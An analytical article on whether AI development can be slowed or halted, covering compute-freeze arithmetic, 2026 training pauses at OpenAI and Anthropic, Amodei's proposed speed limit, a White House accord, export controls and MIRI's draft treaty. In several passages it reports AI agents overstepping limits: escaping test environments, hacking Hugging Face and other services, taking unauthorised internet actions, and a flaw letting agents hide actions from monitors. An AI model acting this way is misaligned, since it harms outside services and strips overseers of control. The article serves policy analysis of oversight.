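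Whether a pause leads to proper oversight depends a lot on how long the rules take to write. Kristina Ortez, who is helping to draft New Mexico's rules, thinks the process could take 18 to 24 months. If it takes 24, an 18-month moratorium would end six months before the rules were ready.

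## Whether the development of AI models can be slowed or halted

If a state stops approving data centres, companies can still train models in the existing ones. Even if all construction ended, a great many chips would remain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Researchers would also keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips. Slowing AI development therefore requires limits on training or research, and so far only the companies have imposed any, for a few weeks at a time.

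### What a freeze on computing power would do

The result of a training run depends on its training compute and on efficiency, meaning how much the developer gets from each operation. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Efficiency is much harder to measure, but suppose it improves threefold a year. If compute grows fivefold, effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A freeze that kept the largest runs at their present size would reduce that growth to threefold.

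That looks like a cut of four-fifths, but it overstates the effect. Models tend to improve by a similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.41$$

Progress would continue at about 41% of its former rate, so what used to take a year would take nearly two and a half. The table shows how much this rate depends on efficiency.

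| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly gain before the freeze | Yearly gain during it | Share of former rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold throughout | 15-fold | 3-fold | 41% |
| Sixfold throughout | 30-fold | 6-fold | 53% |
| Threefold, falling to twofold | 15-fold | 2-fold | 26% |
| Threefold, rising to ninefold | 15-fold | 9-fold | 81% |

The third row covers the case where finding better methods also requires compute. Researchers test an idea by training many small models with and without it, and some ideas show a benefit only in large models. With a fixed stock of chips, these experiments would compete for computing time with each other and with services for paying customers.

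The last row allows for AI systems that do more of the research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which found that help from AI made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If such help doubled the speed of efficiency research during a freeze, two years of threefold gains would take one year. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so a freeze on compute could slow AI development severely or only mildly.

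A ban on new data centres would not immediately stop training compute from growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A developer could therefore rent chips from other users. OpenAI could never get all of them, but if it did, it would have seven to ten times as much computing power, enough for its training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for 14 to 17 months. Data centres already under construction would add to the supply.

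### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so an unfinished model has many chances to get out of its test environment.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case.

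OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in the same month the company also suspended internal access to a model that was trained for long tasks and had failed in ways earlier tests had not caught.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capabilities "critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

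OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Some of the new safeguards need extra computing power for as long as they operate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors. This slows development only modestly, because OpenAI's total computing power is growing about fourfold a year, or 20% in roughly seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's figures.

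In its most complete stop, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

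Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October finding a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's delay

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed its first pause, of some reinforcement learning training, after its AI model Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

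Anthropic gave more detail in October, in its filing for a stock market listing. According to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*, four models had reached real outside computer systems during security tests because somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended some security tests and the riskier reinforcement learning environments.

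The filing also disclosed a delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this the main news of an essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

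Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Based on the earlier calculation, if methods keep improving at 41% of the usual rate of progress, a six-week delay sets progress back by roughly three and a half weeks. The setback could be smaller, because Anthropic may also have more chips by January.

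The company has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The transfers could slow its progress for longer than the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* correctly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. It still accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus is legally risky. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not interrupt its sales.

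| What the company stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, product work |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests |
| Anthropic: riskier RL environments and some security tests | Several weeks in summer | Other training |
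| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller research projects, sales of existing models |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models |

In early December 2026 Anthropic's last two pauses were still in force, but OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models two months earlier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The industry as a whole had not slowed, and Anthropic could lose customers to Google if it waited much longer.

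### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei had first called for a slower pace on 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for anyone else, and in October it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. The second step could break competition law unless the government approves it, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

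The November essay, presented as part two, sets out five principles for a federal law. Four of them concern safety checks:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and officials could block training or use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
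- Safety and security requirements would rise with a model's capabilities.

The fifth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, and give people time to study the new model first.

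Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts. A law with outside evaluators would be a better check.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow down a little. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the start of self-improvement to the dangerous stage. On that assumption, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's own rule would add 84 days in total, and the 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add 540 days, or about 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because human researchers and older models would keep working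 during each wait. The proposed law would therefore add a useful amount of time, but Anthropic's rule would add very little.

Amodei says a complete halt is neither practical nor desirable. A few hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. A regulator would find this harder to check than a waiting period, because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a machine is.

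Employees of AI companies also asked for a slower pace, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Like the biologists who asked for a pause in 1974, they do the work themselves, but their employers have products to sell. They can refuse certain tasks or resign, but the companies can replace most of them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. He called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest builders of data centres, did not sign.

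The signatories promised internal controls, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines set when administration officials met them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor whether its models get into systems unexpectedly. The minimum standards for its controls, which the auditor will audit against, are not due until 31 January 2027, by which date the company will also "aim" to have the committee meet.

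None of this limits how fast a company trains models or how large it makes them. It could still help later efforts to slow AI, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened inside the companies, where regulators have had little access. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force.

A binding limit on training would need a new act of Congress, since the Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping dangerous work. A law would let one agency treat every American developer alike, so no company would lose customers by being the only one to wait. It would not directly affect developers abroad.

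### Export controls and talks with China

The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. In December 2025, however, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers.

Export controls slow a rival but not the leading American companies. They could still make an American slowdown easier, because fewer chips for China would lengthen the American lead. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States wanted to stay ahead, that lead would be roughly the longest it could pause by itself. Anthropic's six weeks are between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

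The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. An international agreement would be easier to verify if nearly all advanced chips still came from a few factories in Taiwan. Export controls may therefore allow more time to reach an agreement but make it harder to verify.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI. China confirmed the dialogue but used a plainer name than the American "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two leaders also agreed that safety measures were necessary, according to iDNES.cz (2026). An incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. The channel doesn't limit the training of AI models, but officials would need this kind of contact before they could negotiate a limit.

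### A treaty to stop training

The most detailed proposal for a full halt is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI, a group in California, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods.

To slow or halt AI development, governments would first count chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be registered and moved to a monitored site. Inspectors would also watch the factories that make AI chips, to ensure that every new chip was counted.

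The draft then limits what people may do with the chips. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a four-hundredth of that used for Grok 3, the largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in 2025. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. They could keep using existing models, but the draft caps further training of those models at 10²³ FLOP.

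The two thresholds fit together. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches about 40% of that in practice, so the time that 16 of them would need for a forbidden run is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about five years. Somebody with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could break the rule, but only very slowly.

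The draft also forbids some research, which is probably its most controversial provision. A cap on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. If efficiency kept growing threefold a year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 3 after about five and a half years, and at sixfold growth it could do so after little more than three. The coalition would therefore ban work that makes training more efficient or helps people hide training. Inspectors can't detect such research by counting chips, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

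Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt to AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, adds that chips could contain switches that let regulators turn them off in an emergency, but admits that these would not be enough because a disaster may come without warning. MIRI's team accepts that the political will for a treaty to halt development does not yet exist.

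### Rival states and secret training

Critics of a slowdown most often object that another country would carry on. Unilateral restraint has sometimes been safe, as when Nixon gave up biological weapons, but he kept nuclear weapons that could deter a Soviet attack. Someone who believes that advanced AI will decide which country is militarily dominant won't accept that anything else could substitute for it. Supporters of a halt reply that an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rivals, so neither would gain from building one. Chinese and American leaders would both have to believe this for it to lead to a halt, and many experts don't.

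The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it, so a treaty on AI would need better checks. Training a large model leaves physical traces that would help inspectors. Repeating the Grok 3 training run in 100 days would take about 120,000 H100 chips and 160 megawatts, enough power for a small city. A government would find it hard to hide a data centre of that size from satellites and spies.

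But 120,000 chips are only about 0.6% of those sold by the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the world's chips to be confident that nobody had hidden that many. A violator could also spread the training run over a year, which would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. A treaty would probably catch a project to overtake the best existing models, since that would need many more chips, but it could much more easily miss an attempt to copy an old model.

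### Catch-up growth and lost benefits

A burst of progress might also follow a pause. If governments banned training for two years while chipmakers kept tripling the world's computing power each year, developers would return to nine times as many chips and could make several advances at once. AI Impacts explains that this could be worse than steady progress because safety researchers and everyone else would have little time with each new level of capability.

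The historical search for such bursts found only one partial example. AI is also an unusual case because AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a long ban on training would leave chipmakers with fewer sales and less reason to expand. A short pause is more likely to be followed by catching up, because companies keep their staff, chip orders and smaller experiments, as Anthropic has done. MIRI's draft is better protected against this than a simple moratorium because it restricts chips and research as well as training.

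A halt would also give up benefits, perhaps including new medicines. If Anyone Builds It replies that people could keep the AI tools they already have, and that governments could exempt medical AI as long as it stayed narrow and supervised. The exemption would be hard to define, because the models that help with medical research are often the same general ones that write software. The website says American regulators have been far too strict about medicines, housing and nuclear power, so it is not against technology in general.

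Whether a halt is worth the lost benefits depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 50% would give up many medicines to avoid it, while someone who thinks it is one in a million would consider the halt more harmful than the risk.

### Who would hold the switch

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to Amodei's proposals on different grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep out newcomers.

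Amodei's plan partly addresses Le Pogam's complaint. Mynavi News reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that officials would have to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. The rules would therefore not cover a small firm until it became a serious competitor, which is when the complaint starts to matter. A waiting period might help smaller rivals, since it would delay the leaders most.

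The objection is stronger against a worldwide halt. An international body would know where every large cluster was, and whoever controlled the emergency switches could threaten to turn off another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI research. Hackers would want that power too. Supporters can reply that a few executives already make decisions that affect everyone, with no public procedure, which is a good reason to regulate the companies but doesn't make the switches safe.

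### The administration's case against slowing

Trump holds that AI development cannot be held back, and he does not share the fear that people could lose control of it. When he set up the Super Intelligence Force in October, he said its purpose was to keep America ahead and that many people expected AI to matter more than the industrial revolution. If they are right, falling behind China would be extremely damaging, and a president would need very good evidence of danger before accepting that risk.

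The administration prefers to have companies control their own models while continuing to develop them at full speed. Its officials also play down some of the immediate dangers. At the December meeting, they repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which protects most private data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The argument about China is reasonable as long as China has not agreed to slow down, but it is a weaker reason not to ask China to do so. It also applies much less to a wait of 60 to 90 days than to a long halt, because each wait is shorter than the lead Amodei describes. Repeated waits would gradually use up that lead. The claim that nobody can slow AI is harder to defend, because OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September and was still operating in October. However, no government or company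 has yet gotten the competitors to stop at the same time.
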